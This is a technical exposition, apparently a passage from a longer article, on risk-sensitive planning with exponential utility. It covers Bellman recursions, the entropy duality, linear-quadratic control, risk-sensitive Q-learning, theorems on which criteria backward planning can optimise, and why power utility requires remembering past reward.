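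*Continuous-time Markov decision processes with exponential utility* (Zhang, 2016) proves the equation for non-negative costs and much more general state spaces. An exactly optimal continuation may not exist in this setting, so the proof uses continuations within ε of the best value and then lets ε shrink to zero. It allows policies that randomise and use the entire history, but these do no better than deterministic Markov policies.

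To return to units of reward, put V(t, s) = −(1/a) log W(t, s). The recursion becomes

V(t, s) = max over d of −(1/a) log E[ exp(−a(r + V(t+1, s′))) | s, d ],

with V(T, s) = 0. This is the ordinary Bellman recursion with the entropic certainty equivalent in place of the expectation, and it turns into the ordinary recursion as a approaches zero. If the state and action determine r, the reward comes out of the logarithm and leaves

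V(t, s) = max over d of { r − (1/a) log E[ exp(−aV(t+1, s′)) | s, d ] }.

Neither form contains the reward collected so far. The planner can therefore use the same state space as for expected return, and the computation is the same size apart from some exponentials and logarithms. Sinha, Geist and Mahajan (2026), in *Risk-seeking conservative policy iteration with agent-state based policies for Dec-POMDPs*, set out the logarithmic form and note that the resulting policy is deterministic and depends only on the state and date. The plan is also strongly time consistent, as it is for expected return.

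The recursion goes back to Howard and Matheson's *Risk-Sensitive Markov Decision Processes* (1972), which gave the field its name. According to the summary *[Paper Note] Risk-sensitive Markov decision processes* (2024), they began with what they called the delta property: if every prize in a lottery rises by the same amount, the lottery's certainty equivalent must rise by that amount too. This restricted them to linear and exponential utility, and the multiplicative recursion followed. They used the recursion to work backwards through problems of finite length, then turned to processes that never end.

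For an endless process, they looked for the policy with the highest *certain equivalent gain*, the amount by which the certainty equivalent grows per period in the long run. Under a stationary policy, each step of the recursion multiplies the list of values W(s) by the same matrix, whose entries are the transition probabilities times exp(−a × reward). After many steps, the largest eigenvalue λ of this matrix determines how the values grow, and the gain is −(1/a) log λ.

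Suppose a machine earns 10 in each good period and 0 in each bad one, and half of all periods are good in the long run. If the periods are independent and a = 0.1, each is worth 3.80, like the gamble above. Now suppose instead that each period has a 0.9 probability of being the same type as the one before. The average is still 5 per period, but the matrix has the rows (0.331, 0.037) and (0.1, 0.9), its largest eigenvalue is 0.906, and the gain falls to 0.98. Long runs of bad periods make the total much more variable, which lowers the gain even though no single period has become riskier.

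Howard and Matheson found the best stationary policy by policy iteration. The planner solves for the gain and relative values of the current policy, switches actions in any state where another action gives a higher certainty equivalent, and repeats. Sassone and Pang (2026), in *Two-timescale variational Q-learning for ergodic risk-sensitive control of Markov chains*, state that the theory works in finite problems if the process can get from any state to any other under every stationary policy. A stationary policy is then optimal exactly when it picks a minimising action in every state of the long-run version of the recursion.

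If the planner cares about the total over an endless horizon instead of the average, the value may be infinite. Liu and Koenig (2012), in *Existence and Finiteness Conditions for Risk-Sensitive Planning*, report that a stationary deterministic policy is optimal if all rewards have the same sign. They also give an example in which an agent tries repeatedly to reach a goal. Each attempt costs 1 and succeeds with probability 1/2, so the expected cost is 2. But with a = log 2, each further failure halves the probability and doubles the weight exp(a × cost), so every term of the expected disutility equals 1 and the sum is infinite. A second action costs 2 per attempt and has the same chance of success. Its expected disutility is also infinite, so the criterion ranks the two actions equally, even though the first costs less in every possible outcome. The expected disutility of the first action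 is finite when a is below log 2, or about 0.69, and that of the second is finite when a is below half of that.

Discounting would keep the total bounded, but it also changes the risk aversion from one step to the next, so the optimal rule may change with the date. Zhang, Sinha and colleagues (2026) explain in *Approximate Solution of Infinite-horizon Risk-sensitive Markov Decision Processes* that, with a one-step discount factor b, the best value at risk aversion a depends on the best value of the next state at risk aversion ab.

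### Turning it into an ordinary control problem

Although exponential utility applies one curved function to the whole return Z, the problem is in one sense already a Markov decision problem, because exp(−aZ) is a product of one-step factors. The lecture notes *Risk Sensitive MDPs* combine each factor with the transition probabilities in a "disutility matrix". The recursion then has the standard form, except that the rows of the matrix need not add up to one.

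When rewards are never negative, the missing probability at each step, 1 − exp(−ar), is the chance that the planner reaches the hidden target at that step. Otherwise the planner moves on to the next state. This is an ordinary problem of maximising the chance of reaching the target, with one extra state to record success.

A more general conversion keeps the rewards additive and changes the probabilities. It uses *relative entropy*, a measure of how far one distribution q is from another distribution p:

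D(q‖p) = Σ q log(q/p).

This is zero when q and p agree and positive otherwise. For any X with a finite certainty equivalent,

−(1/a) log E_p[exp(−aX)] = min over q of { E_q[X] + (1/a) D(q‖p) }.

The right side is the minimum, over distributions q, of the expected value of X plus a penalty of 1/a per unit of relative entropy from p. The least favourable distribution, q*, gives each outcome a probability proportional to p · exp(−aX), so bad outcomes become more likely than under p. Lleo and Runggaldier (2025), in *Exploratory Randomization for Discrete-Time Linear Exponential Quadratic Gaussian (LEQG) Problem*, state the result in physics terms, as a duality between free energy and entropy, and credit it to a 1996 paper by Dai Pra and colleagues.

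The proof is short. Substituting the formula for q* into D(q‖q*) gives

D(q‖q*) = D(q‖p) + a E_q[X] + log E_p[exp(−aX)].

Dividing by a and rearranging shows that the expression inside the braces equals the certainty equivalent plus D(q‖q*)/a. The last term is never negative, and it is zero only when q = q*.

For the gamble between 10 and 0 with a = 0.1, the new probability of winning is 0.269, so the expected prize falls from 5 to 2.69. The relative entropy is 0.111. Multiplying it by 1/a = 10 and adding the result to the expected prize gives 3.80, as before. For the first-stage coin, the reweighted chance of getting the 100 is about 1 in 22,000, so an agent this risk-averse values the coin almost as though it could not win.

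Applying the identity at every step, with r determined by the state and action, gives

V(t, s) = max over d of min over q of { r + E_q[V(t+1, s′)] + (1/a) D(q‖p) },

where p is the true distribution of s′ given s and d. Sassone and Pang derive the same form for long-run costs. It describes a game in which the planner picks an action and an imagined opponent then picks the transition probabilities. If one fixes the opponent's best reply to each action, what remains is an ordinary problem of maximising expected reward, with new transition probabilities and a small extra payment at each step. The catch is that the reweighting depends on V, so one must solve the original problem to find it.

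The game gives another reason to use exponential utility. Someone who cares only about expected reward, but doubts the model, might plan against nearby models and give less weight to the more distant ones. If relative entropy measures the distance, this person makes the same plan as a risk-averse person who trusts the model, so their choices alone cannot show which motive they have. *Continuous-time Risk-sensitive Reinforcement Learning via Quadratic Variation Penalty* (Jia, 2024) gives both motives for the criterion.

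### The continuous-time equation

Suppose the state x moves as a diffusion, with drift μ(x, d) and volatility σ(x, d), and reward arrives at the rate r(x, d). Over a short interval Δ, the planner's value changes by a small random amount with variance of about σ²V_x²Δ, where subscripts denote derivatives. For small gambles, the certainty equivalent is the mean minus a/2 times the variance, and the error shrinks faster than Δ. Letting Δ go to zero gives

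0 = V_t + max over d of { r + μV_x + ½σ²V_xx − (a/2)σ²V_x² }.

Without the last term, this is the standard Hamilton–Jacobi–Bellman equation for expected reward. The squared-gradient term penalizes risk when noise moves the state in a direction that changes the value. Jia's version for reinforcement learning has a corresponding penalty, the *quadratic variation* of the value along the path, which is its accumulated squared fluctuation.

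The squared term makes the equation nonlinear even when there is nothing to choose. The exponential form avoids this. If W = exp(−aV), then

0 = W_t + min over d of { μW_x + ½σ²W_xx − arW }.

Substituting W_x = −aV_x W and W_xx = (a²V_x² − aV_xx)W, then dividing by −aW, recovers the equation for V. Dividing by a negative number turns the minimum into a maximum. For a fixed policy, the equation for W is linear, which is one reason theorists often work with it. *Ergodic Risk-Sensitive Control* (Biswas and Borkar, 2023) surveys four decades of research on the long-run version.

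Past reward also drops out of an investment problem. An investor can hold any amount d of an asset that earns an average of 5 per cent a year above cash, with a volatility of 20 per cent. The state x is the gain so far, and the investor has exponential utility of the final gain. A solution of the form V = x + k(t) has V_x = 1 and V_xx = 0, so the investor maximises 0.05d − (a/2)(0.04)d², and the best amount is 1.25/a. With a = 0.01, the investor holds 125 of the asset from the first day to the last, whether they have gained or lost 1,000. This plan is easy to compute and follow, but few investors would still hold the same amount if their wealth had grown a hundredfold.

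### Linear systems, quadratic costs and breakdown

Engineers often model a system whose next state is a linear function of the current state and control plus Gaussian noise, and whose costs are quadratic. In the exponential version of this problem, the controller minimises (1/a) log E[exp(aC)], where C is the total cost. David Jacobson solved it in 1973 for a controller who observes the state exactly, and Peter Whittle later solved it for noisy observations.

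Dynamic programming works here because the value function stays quadratic. Take a single state variable with noise variance v, and suppose the value at the next date is ½Px′² plus a constant. If z is the expected next state, averaging exp(½aPx′²) over the noise gives another exponential of a quadratic, in which P becomes

P̃ = P/(1 − avP).

The controller then solves the usual problem with P̃ in place of P. The best control is still proportional to the current state, but the noise now affects it. When a is zero, P̃ = P, and the noise raises the expected cost without changing the control rule.

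For example, suppose x′ = x + u + w, where u is the control and w is noise with variance 1. The penalty is ½u² now and ½x′² at the end. The best control is −x/(2 − a), which removes half of the expected deviation when a = 0, two thirds when a = 0.5 and 91 per cent when a = 0.9. A controller with a larger a is more risk-averse, so it accepts a larger penalty now to avoid a large deviation later.

The solution exists only when a < 1. The probability of a large shock w falls like exp(−w²/2), while exp(aC) grows like exp(aw²/2), so for a ≥ 1 the expectation is infinite whatever the controller does. In general, avP must be below 1 at every step. With several state variables, N⁻¹ − aP must be positive definite at every step, where N is the noise covariance matrix. The Stanford lecture slides *Linear Exponential Quadratic Regulator* give this condition and call its failure "neurotic breakdown".

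The critical value of a falls as the horizon lengthens, so a problem that has a solution over a short horizon can have none over a longer one at the same level of risk aversion. Suppose the controller in the example also pays ½x² at each date before the last. With one step to go, a must be below 1. With two steps, the value coefficient after the first step is 1 + 1/(2 − a), and a must be below 2 − √2, or about 0.59. The limit approaches 0.5 as more steps are added.

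The game with the opponent explains the breakdown. For Gaussian noise, the opponent's best reply in this problem shifts the mean of the noise by g, with a penalty of g²/(2av). The shift raises the next value to ½P(z + g)². Both terms are quadratic in g. If P is below 1/(av), the penalty grows faster and the opponent stops at a finite shift, which gives exactly ½P̃z². Otherwise the opponent can gain without limit by increasing the shift. All plans are then equally bad by the criterion, as in Liu and Koenig's example, so consistency does not help in choosing one.

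Well below the critical value, modest risk aversion can have little effect on average performance. The Stanford slides compare three controllers on a chain of connected states.

| a used by the controller | Mean cost | Standard deviation of cost | Cost criterion with a = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.320 | 0.387 | 1.062 |
| 1.25 | 0.335 | 0.354 | 0.792 |
| 2 | 0.386 | 0.348 | 0.735 |

Moving from 0 to 1.25 raises the mean cost by about 5 per cent and lowers the standard deviation by about 8 per cent. Going on to 2 raises the mean by a further 15 per cent but barely changes the standard deviation. The last column still improves because it heavily weights rare, very high costs.

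Lleo and Runggaldier add random exploration to the linear-quadratic problem by perturbing each control with Gaussian noise. The opponent in their game can shift both this noise and the system noise, and incurs an entropy penalty for both. Reinforcement learning researchers often add an entropy term by hand to encourage exploration. Lleo and Runggaldier argue that their derivation justifies such a term, since the penalty follows from the duality.

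### Learning the values from experience

All these methods assume that the planner knows the transition probabilities, but *Q-learning* doesn't need them. It keeps an estimate for every pair of state and action, and after each observed transition it moves that pair's estimate a little towards the value calculated from the transition. For expected reward this works because the value calculated from a single transition is right on average.

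*Reinforcement Learning for Exponential Utility* (Thoppe, Naskar and colleagues, 2026) points out that the logarithmic recursion does not have this property, because the expectation is inside the logarithm. In the gamble between 10 and 0, the certainty equivalent of a single observed prize is the prize itself, so a learner who averages these certainty equivalents gets 5, the risk-neutral value. A learner who averages exp(−0.1 × prize) instead gets 0.684, and taking the logarithm and dividing by −0.1 gives the correct value, 3.80. Learning should therefore use the multiplicative form. *Non-stationary Risk-sensitive Reinforcement Learning* (2022) calls this form the exponential Bellman equation and credits work from 2021 with showing that it also makes such algorithms easier to analyse.

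Borkar (2002), in *Q-learning for risk-sensitive control*, had already used the multiplicative form to learn the best long-run policy. Written for rewards, the update after action d in state s brings reward r and next state s′ is

q(s, d) ← (1 − α) q(s, d) + α · exp(−ar) · min over d′ of q(s′, d′) / q(s₀, d₀),

where α is a small step size and (s₀, d₀) is a fixed reference pair. Without the division, the estimates would grow or shrink without end. With it, q(s₀, d₀) settles at Howard and Matheson's eigenvalue λ for the best policy, so the learner also finds the gain. Borkar proved that the estimates converge to the correct values with probability one.

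Convergence can be erratic in practice. Sassone and Pang note that taking exponentials of costs and dividing by an estimate can both magnify errors. Their algorithm uses the relative-entropy form, so its main update is additive, and a second, faster update tracks the reweighted transition probabilities. They tested it on a queue with unknown arrival and service rates, where the controller chooses how much effort to put into serving customers. The algorithm's estimates had smaller average errors and varied less than those of Borkar's method, especially in short runs. It also needs a second table, with an entry for every possible transition.

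## Why only linear and exponential utilities qualify

A planner can ignore past reward if its utility function is exponential or linear (linear utility means maximising expected return). No other utility function allows this. The proof ends in the same equation that singled out exponential discounting. Researchers in reinforcement learning and in finance have proved related results for criteria that need not be expected utilities. A drawback of exponential utility is that the planner refuses some bets however large the prize.

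### The functional equation

Suppose U is increasing and adding a known amount c to every outcome never changes how the planner ranks two gambles. Then U(x + c), as a function of x, gives the same ranking of gambles as U(x).

Two utility functions that rank all gambles alike can differ only in their zero point and their unit, like Celsius and Fahrenheit. To see why, take a low amount, a high amount and some x between them. There is a probability p at which x for sure is exactly as good as the high amount with probability p and the low amount otherwise. Any function with the same ranking must make these options equal at the same p, so it places x at the same fraction of the way from low to high. For each c there are therefore numbers m(c), which is positive, and n(c) such that

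U(x + c) = m(c) U(x) + n(c) for every x.

Adding a constant to U changes no choice, so let U(0) = 0. Putting x = 0 then shows that n(c) is just U(c), which gives

U(x + c) = m(c) U(x) + U(c).

The left side stays the same if x and c swap places, so the right side must as well. Setting the two versions equal and rearranging gives

U(x) (m(c) − 1) = U(c) (m(x) − 1).

If m(c) is 1 for every c, then U(x + c) = U(x) + U(c). This is Cauchy's equation, and its only increasing solutions are straight lines. If m(c) differs from 1 for some c, fixing that c shows that U(x) = K(m(x) − 1) for some constant K. Substituting this into the equation for U(x + c) leaves

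m(x + c) = m(x) m(c).

The function m satisfies the same equation as the weights of a consistent delay-based discounter, so m(x) = exp(−ax) and U(x) = K(exp(−ax) − 1). When a is positive, K must be negative for U to increase, which gives exponential utility up to the choice of zero and unit. A negative a gives a risk-seeking planner. If the planner has already collected c, the factor m(c) = exp(−ac) moves outside the expectation.

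Even a sum of two exponential utilities does not qualify. Take U(x) = −exp(−0.05x) − exp(−0.2x) and the two-stage example, in which a coin adds 100 or 0 and the agent then chooses between a sure 4 and equal chances of 10 and 0. After receiving 0, the agent takes the sure 4, which has expected utility −1.27, over the gamble, which has −1.37. After receiving 100, the agent gambles, because the second term has almost vanished and the agent chooses almost as if it had exponential utility with a = 0.05. Averaging exponential discount functions leads to reversals of plans in much the same way.

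### Constant absolute risk aversion

Economists usually describe the same property with a local measure of risk aversion. Toda (2017), in *Risk Aversion*, sets it up with an investor who has wealth w and can either hold a small gamble with mean zero or pay a sure amount to be rid of it. Expanding the utility of both options around w shows that the investor will pay about

½ × variance × A(w), where A(w) = −U″(w)/U′(w).

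Economists call A the *absolute risk aversion* at w, or the Arrow–Pratt measure. Dividing by U′ makes A independent of the unit of utility. One of the measure's two sources is John Pratt's 1964 article *Risk aversion in the small and in the large*, reprinted as Pratt (2013), which also covers risk aversion that decreases with wealth.

If adding c never changes a ranking, A = −U″/U′ must be the same at every level of wealth. Setting it equal to a constant a means that the logarithm of U′ falls at rate a. Marginal utility is then proportional to exp(−ax), and integrating it gives exponential utility, or a straight line if a is zero. Under logarithmic utility, by contrast, A(w) is 1/w, so an investor with 1,000 would pay about ten times as much to avoid a given small gamble as one with 10,000.

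### Which criteria can a planner optimise backwards?

The argument so far assumes that the planner maximises expected utility. A planner might instead care about the median return or the average of the worst tenth of outcomes. In *Beyond Average Return in Markov Decision Processes*, Marthe, Garivier and Vernade (2023) asked which criteria of any kind backward planning can optimise exactly.

They gave the planner as much information about the future as possible. In *distributional reinforcement learning*, the learner tracks the whole probability distribution of the remaining return from each state, not only its average. Their idealised algorithm starts at the last date. For each state and action, it combines the distribution of the immediate reward with the distributions stored for the next states. It then picks the action whose distribution scores highest, stores that distribution and moves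 back one date.

Marthe and colleagues call a criterion *Bellman optimisable* if this procedure reaches the best achievable score in every finite problem, from every state and date. Storing exact distributions is infeasible in large problems, but it preserves all information about the future. If the procedure fails for a criterion, then no Bellman recursion can optimise that criterion exactly.

They proved that a Bellman-optimisable criterion must have two properties.

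- *Independence*: if gamble A is at least as good as gamble B, it remains so when the planner mixes each of them, in the same proportions, with a third gamble C.
- *Translation*: if A is at least as good as B, it remains so when the same amount is added to every outcome of both.

For each property, they constructed a small problem in which a criterion without that property leads to the wrong plan. In the problem for independence, chance sends the planner left or right. The planner chooses between A and B on the left and always gets C on the right. With backward planning, the planner chooses between A and B without considering C.

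Backward planning can fail to maximize the median. Suppose the planner goes right with probability 0.4 and receives 10. Otherwise it goes left and chooses between a sure 1 and a gamble that pays 10 with probability 0.4 and nothing otherwise. The sure 1 has the higher median, so a planner working backward chooses it, and the median for the whole problem is 1. Choosing the gamble would raise the overall chance of getting 10 to 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.64, and the median to 10.

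Translation, which means adding a constant to the reward, causes a simpler problem. Suppose the planner first collects a guaranteed reward c and then chooses between A and B. Backward planning compares A and B without c, although the criterion applies to the total reward. If adding c to both reverses their ranking, backward planning chooses the wrong option.

The expected utility theorem of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern implies that any continuous criterion with the independence property ranks gambles by the expected value of some function f of the outcome. The translation property then determines the shape of f.

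The functional equation would finish the proof, but Marthe and colleagues use calculus. Let φ(h) be the certainty equivalent of an even chance of 0 or h. By translation, adding x to both outcomes must raise the certainty equivalent by x, so

½ f(x) + ½ f(x + h) = f(x + φ(h)) for every x.

Differentiating once with respect to h and setting h = 0 gives φ′(0) = ½. Differentiating again gives

½ f″(x) = φ″(0) f′(x) + ¼ f″(x),

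and therefore f″(x) = 4φ″(0) f′(x). The ratio −f″/f′ is constant, so f is a straight line or an exponential. This route needs f to be smooth, which they justify by an approximation argument. The functional equation needs only an increasing function.

By their Theorem 2, the only Bellman-optimisable criteria that are continuous in the Wasserstein distance are the expected return and the certainty equivalents (1/λ) log E[exp(λX)], where λ corresponds to −a. Criteria that rank gambles the same way count as the same criterion.

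(One formula in the paper contains a slip. For a normally distributed return with mean μ and variance σ², it gives the certainty equivalent as μ + λσ². Since log E[exp(λX)] = λμ + λ²σ²/2, the correct value is μ + λσ²/2, or μ − aσ²/2. The proof doesn't use this formula.)

### What the theorem covers

The *Wasserstein distance* between two distributions is the average gap between their quantiles, so moving a tiny amount of probability a short way changes the distribution only a little. The continuity condition rules out the worst possible return as a criterion. This criterion has both properties, and a planner can maximise it by working backwards and assuming the worst next state at every step, but a one-in-a-billion chance of disaster changes it completely. It is the limit of the entropic certainty equivalent as a goes to infinity. Quantiles such as the median are not continuous either, but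 backward planning fails for them anyway because they lack independence.

The theorem also assumes a finite horizon, no discounting and the original state space. Past reward only shifts the remaining return, but discounting also rescales it, so exponential utility would need a different a at each time step. A planner who adds past reward to the state can optimise other utility functions too.

That remedy works for criteria that lack only the translation property, such as other expected utilities. Memory alone does not help the planner who maximises the median, because on reaching the left branch they have collected nothing and still prefer the sure 1 that they rejected in the initial evaluation.

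The result also means that keeping entire distributions, as distributional methods do, does not enlarge the set of criteria that a planner can optimise exactly. Each criterion in that set needs only one number per state. Marthe and colleagues think distributional methods perform well in practice for other reasons, such as more stable learning and better exploration.

### Evaluating a plan is easier than choosing one

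Backward recursion can also predict how a fixed policy will perform, and it can compute many more statistics for this purpose. Rowland, Dadashi and colleagues (2019), in *Statistics and Samples in Distributional Reinforcement Learning*, call a set of statistics *Bellman closed* if their values at the current state can always be calculated from the immediate reward and their values at the next states.

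The mean is closed on its own. The second moment is not, but the two are closed together. If r is the immediate reward and Z the return after it, then, for a known r,

E[(r + Z)²] = r² + 2r E[Z] + E[Z²].

The expansion of (r + Z)^k for any higher k likewise involves only moments of Z up to the kth, so for any K the first K moments are closed under the backward recursion. Computing the first two moments backwards therefore gives the exact variance of a policy's return.

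The same two numbers are not enough to choose a policy. Suppose a planner wants the highest second moment and must choose between a sure 6 and equal chances of 10 and 0. The second moments are 36 and 50, so backward planning picks the gamble. But if the planner has already collected 10, the second moments of the total are 256 for the sure 6 and 250 for the gamble. The ranking reverses because the formula gives the mean a weight of 2r, where r is the past reward, and the sure 6 has the higher mean. The recursion for a fixed policy can keep the mean and apply this weight later, but a planner working backward must discard one of the options before knowing the weight.

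The sum of two exponentials behaves the same way. Each exponential has its own recursion, so a policy is easy to evaluate by their sum, but choosing the action with the best sum at each step can give a suboptimal plan.

Rowland and colleagues proved that, with discounting, moments are essentially the only option among statistics that are expected values of a function of the return. Their proof uses a 1970 theorem by Engert, by which finite collections of functions that are closed under shifts of x by a constant contain only combinations of terms of the form xˡ exp(λx). Discounting also rescales x, which rules out every λ except zero and leaves only powers of x.

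Without discounting, the exponential terms remain, and Marthe and colleagues derived the recursion for them. If a planner tracks only a single number, as in an ordinary Bellman equation, the utility function must be linear or exponential.

Quantiles are not closed either. In the median example, replacing the gamble on the left with a sure 0, which has the same median, would reduce the overall median from 10 to 0. Algorithms that learn a finite list of quantiles are therefore approximate, although the error shrinks as the list grows. Marthe and colleagues bounded the error for undiscounted problems and tested the bound on a chain of 70 steps, each giving a reward of 1 or 0 with equal probability. With 1,000 quantiles, the actual error was about half the bound. *Quantile Geometry Regularization for Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still lists the lack of closedness as a limitation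 of quantile methods.

### The same result for risk measures

Mathematicians in finance derived the exponential form in a setting without actions or algorithms. Kupper and Schachermayer (2009), in *Representation Results for Law Invariant Time Consistent Functions*, studied how a person should value an uncertain payment X at successive dates. Let C₀(X) be the sure amount the person considers equivalent to X today, and Cₜ(X) the equivalent amount at date t, given what they have learned by then. Kupper and Schachermayer imposed two main conditions.

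- *Law invariance*: today's value depends only on the probability distribution of X.
- *Time consistency*: replacing X by its value at a later date does not change its value today, so C₀(X) = C₀(Cₜ(X)).

Together with some technical conditions, these imply that C₀ is the certainty equivalent of some expected utility. The utility function can be any continuous, strictly increasing function. This agrees with the splicing argument for total-return evaluation, since X here is the whole payment, including any part already certain.

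Their other theorem adds *cash invariance*, another name for shift additivity. This leaves only the entropic certainty equivalent (where a may again be negative), the expected value and the worst case. Kupper and Schachermayer note that Nagumo, de Finetti and others had already shown that cash invariance forces an expected utility to be linear or exponential. The two conditions thus have separate roles, much as independence and translation do in backward planning.

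The proof for the cash-invariant case starts with a coin flip that adds or subtracts a small ε, together with a sure payment that makes the flip worth nothing. For some value of a, the flip is also worth nothing under exponential utility. If the flip is repeated many times and stopped according to some rule, time consistency and cash invariance imply that the final total is worth the starting amount under both valuations. For any bounded gamble, some stopping rule gives the total almost the same distribution, so by law invariance the two valuations nearly agree on that gamble. The remaining difference vanishes as ε shrinks to zero, so a person's attitude to very small flips determines their attitude to every larger risk.

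The original proof uses infinitely many dates. In *Adapted Law Invariance and Time-Consistent Dynamic Risk Measures*, Beiglböck, Pesenti and Sylvestre (2026) proved that two periods are enough. They also note that law invariance is a strong requirement when information arrives gradually, because it ignores when people learn the outcome.

Suppose two fair coins each pay 10 or 0, and at every step a person values a gamble at the average of its worst half. If the person sees both coins at once, the total is 20, 10 or 0 with probabilities of 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4, and the worst half averages 5. If the person sees one coin at a time, each is worth 0, so the pair is worth 0. Under exponential utility with a = 0.1, the pair is worth 7.60 either way.

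Beiglböck and colleagues replace law invariance with a weaker condition, under which two payments with the same distribution must have the same value only if information about them arrives in the same way. This allows many time-consistent valuations, each built by applying a one-step certainty equivalent backwards. The exponential form is thus special for a static objective, which judges the distribution of the whole return once. A recursive objective can use other certainty equivalents, but its value may depend on when the planner receives information. Marthe, Bounan and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Risk-sensitive Planning via Entropic Risk Measures*, warn that such an objective is harder to interpret and usually approximates the corresponding static one poorly.

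### Bets that an exponential planner always refuses

An agent with exponential utility accepts a fair coin flip between losing L and winning G only if

½ exp(aL) + ½ exp(−aG) < 1.

The second term is always positive, so the agent refuses whenever the first term is at least 1. This happens when L is at least (ln 2)/a, which is about 6.93 for a = 0.1.

| Possible loss | Prize must exceed |
|---|---|
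| 1 | 1.11 |
| 5 | 10.5 |
| 6 | 17.3 |
| 6.9 | 50.7 |
| 7 | No prize is enough |

Even with a 99 per cent chance of winning, the agent refuses to risk 47 for any prize. A millionaire with this utility refuses the same bets as someone with nothing, because the property that lets the agent ignore past reward also makes its current wealth irrelevant.

Rabin (2000), in *Diminishing Marginal Utility of Wealth Cannot Explain Risk Aversion*, cites an example by Hansson in which someone with constant absolute risk aversion is indifferent between a sure $7 and an even chance of $21 or nothing. This seemingly normal degree of caution implies that the person would also prefer the $7 to a 38 per cent chance of any prize, however large.

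Other concave utility functions have the same problem. In *Risk Aversion and Expected-Utility Theory* (2000), Rabin proved a theorem that covers every increasing, concave utility function. It implies, for example, that someone who would turn down an even chance of losing $100 or gaining $110 at any level of wealth must also turn down an even chance of losing $1,000 or gaining any amount. Refusing the small bet means that marginal utility falls noticeably over a couple of hundred dollars. If it keeps falling at that rate, money far above current wealth is worth almost nothing.

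The conclusion depends on the words "at any level of wealth". Someone whose absolute risk aversion declines with wealth may refuse the small bet when poor and accept it when rich, so the conclusion doesn't apply to them. An exponential agent who refuses the bet once refuses it at every level of wealth. The smallest a at which the agent refuses the $100 bet is about 0.0009, and an agent with that a will not risk $770 on a coin flip for any prize.

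Repeating a rejected bet doesn't make it acceptable under exponential utility either, because the certainty equivalents of independent gambles add up. Rabin discusses a colleague of the economist Paul Samuelson who refused an even chance of losing $100 or gaining $200. A package of 100 such bets has an expected gain of $5,000 and only a 1 in 2,300 chance of losing any money. An agent with exponential utility and a = 0.005 still refuses both, because it values one bet at −$1.65 and the package at −$165.

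Rabin mainly criticizes the use of expected utility to explain how people behave, and he suggests that loss aversion better explains their caution about small bets. A designer choosing a criterion for a planner can instead tune a to the scale of the problem. If typical stakes are around 1,000, setting a = 0.001 raises the limit on coin flips from 6.93 to 693.

This works well enough when all the stakes are of similar size. The designer must adjust a when the units change, dividing it by 100 if rewards are converted from pounds to pence. Marthe and colleagues (2025) note that researchers usually normalise rewards, which reduces this problem, but that a remains hard to interpret and practitioners often prefer other measures of risk.

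Tuning a fails when one problem contains both small and large stakes. For the agent to accept a coin flip that risks 700 for a big enough prize, a must be below 0.00099. At that level, an even chance of 10 or 0 is worth 4.99 to the agent, so it is almost indifferent to small risks. Normalising the rewards doesn't help, because it changes all the stakes in proportion. Lowering a as the agent gets richer would make its choices depend on past reward again. In a long or unexplored problem, the right scale may also be unknown at the start.

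Marthe and colleagues offer a partial solution in the same 2025 paper. They compute the optimal policy for every value of a, which is feasible because a finite set of policies covers the whole range. The user can then compare these policies by a more intuitive measure, such as the probability that the return falls below some threshold, instead of choosing a directly. In the two-stage example, a risk-averse agent has only two policies to compare, always gambling and always taking the sure 4.

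## Power utility and the need to remember past reward

An agent with exponential utility feels the same about a given gamble however rich it becomes. Under power utility, U(x) = xᵖ/p with p < 1 and p ≠ 0, the agent minds a given gamble less as its wealth grows. Its absolute risk aversion at wealth x is (1 − p)/x, which halves when wealth doubles. An agent with twice the wealth therefore feels the same about a gamble with twice the stakes, a property economists call constant relative risk aversion. Logarithmic utility is the limiting case as p approaches zero.

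Power utility handles large stakes better. An agent with square-root utility and wealth of 1,000 will risk 700 on a coin flip if the prize is more than about 1,109. When p is negative, the agent still refuses some coin flips however large the prize, but the limit on the loss it will risk rises with its wealth. With U(x) = −1/x, for example, the agent refuses any flip on which it could lose half or more of its wealth.

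The drawback of power utility is that past reward no longer factors out of the utility of a sum. If Z is the future reward, the square root of 100 + Z is not a fixed multiple of the square root of Z, so a planner who has collected 100 may rank the remaining options differently from one who has collected nothing.

### The two-stage decision with square-root utility

In the running example, the agent receives 100 or 0 on a fair coin flip, then chooses between a sure 4 and equal chances of 10 and 0. The table gives the expected square root of the total return.

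| Coin adds | Sure 4 | Gamble | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10.198 | 10.244 | Gamble |
| 0 | 2 | 1.581 | Sure 4 |

The agent values the gamble at 4.94, almost its expected value, after receiving 100, but at only 2.5 after receiving 0. The two options are equally good when the agent has collected 2.25, since the sure 4 then gives a utility of √6.25 = 2.5, and the gamble gives the average of √12.25 = 3.5 and √2.25 = 1.5, which is also 2.5.

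The second stage offers the same choice whichever way the coin landed, and the original state does not record whether the agent received 100 or 0. A Markov policy on that state must therefore treat both branches alike. Always taking the sure 4 has a certainty equivalent of 37.20 for the whole problem, and always gambling has one of 34.96. Choosing at random, with the same probabilities in both branches, gives an expected utility between those of the two fixed rules. The best plan gambles only after the 100 and has a certainty equivalent of 37.48, which no Markov policy on the original state can match. This is only 0.28 more than always taking the sure 4, because the choice matters little to an agent who already has 100.

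### Three readings of "time-inconsistent"

Whether this example makes power utility time-inconsistent depends on what the later self maximises.

Under total-return evaluation, a later self who has received 100 compares √104 with the average of √110 and √100. The average is larger, so this self gambles, as the first self planned. The plan depends on history, but no later self wants to change it.

Under remaining-return evaluation, the later self compares √4 = 2 with ½√10 = 1.58 in both branches and takes the sure 4. The first self planned to gamble after the 100, so this planner is inconsistent. Judged from the start, ignoring the 100 leaves the planner worse off by 0.28, the difference between the two plans.

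A third possibility is that the planner knows exactly what has happened but measures success from a starting point that changes over time. Björk and Murgoci give the example of an investor who maximises E[ln(X_T − x)], where X_T is wealth at the final date and x is wealth at the moment of evaluation. They call this endogenous habit formation. *A regular equilibrium solves the extended HJB system* (2016) interprets this as the investor continually updating a habitual preference about the level of wealth.

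Suppose this investor has 100 and a horizon of ten years. A bank account pays 2 per cent a year, and a risky asset earns an average of 5 percentage points more, with a volatility of 20 per cent. The logarithm is defined only if final wealth stays above 100, so the investor reserves 100 · exp(−0.2) = 81.87, which would grow to 100 in the bank. The investor manages the other 18.13, the surplus, as an ordinary investor with logarithmic utility would. The best amount to hold in the risky asset is 0.05/0.04 = 1.25 times the surplus, or 22.7.

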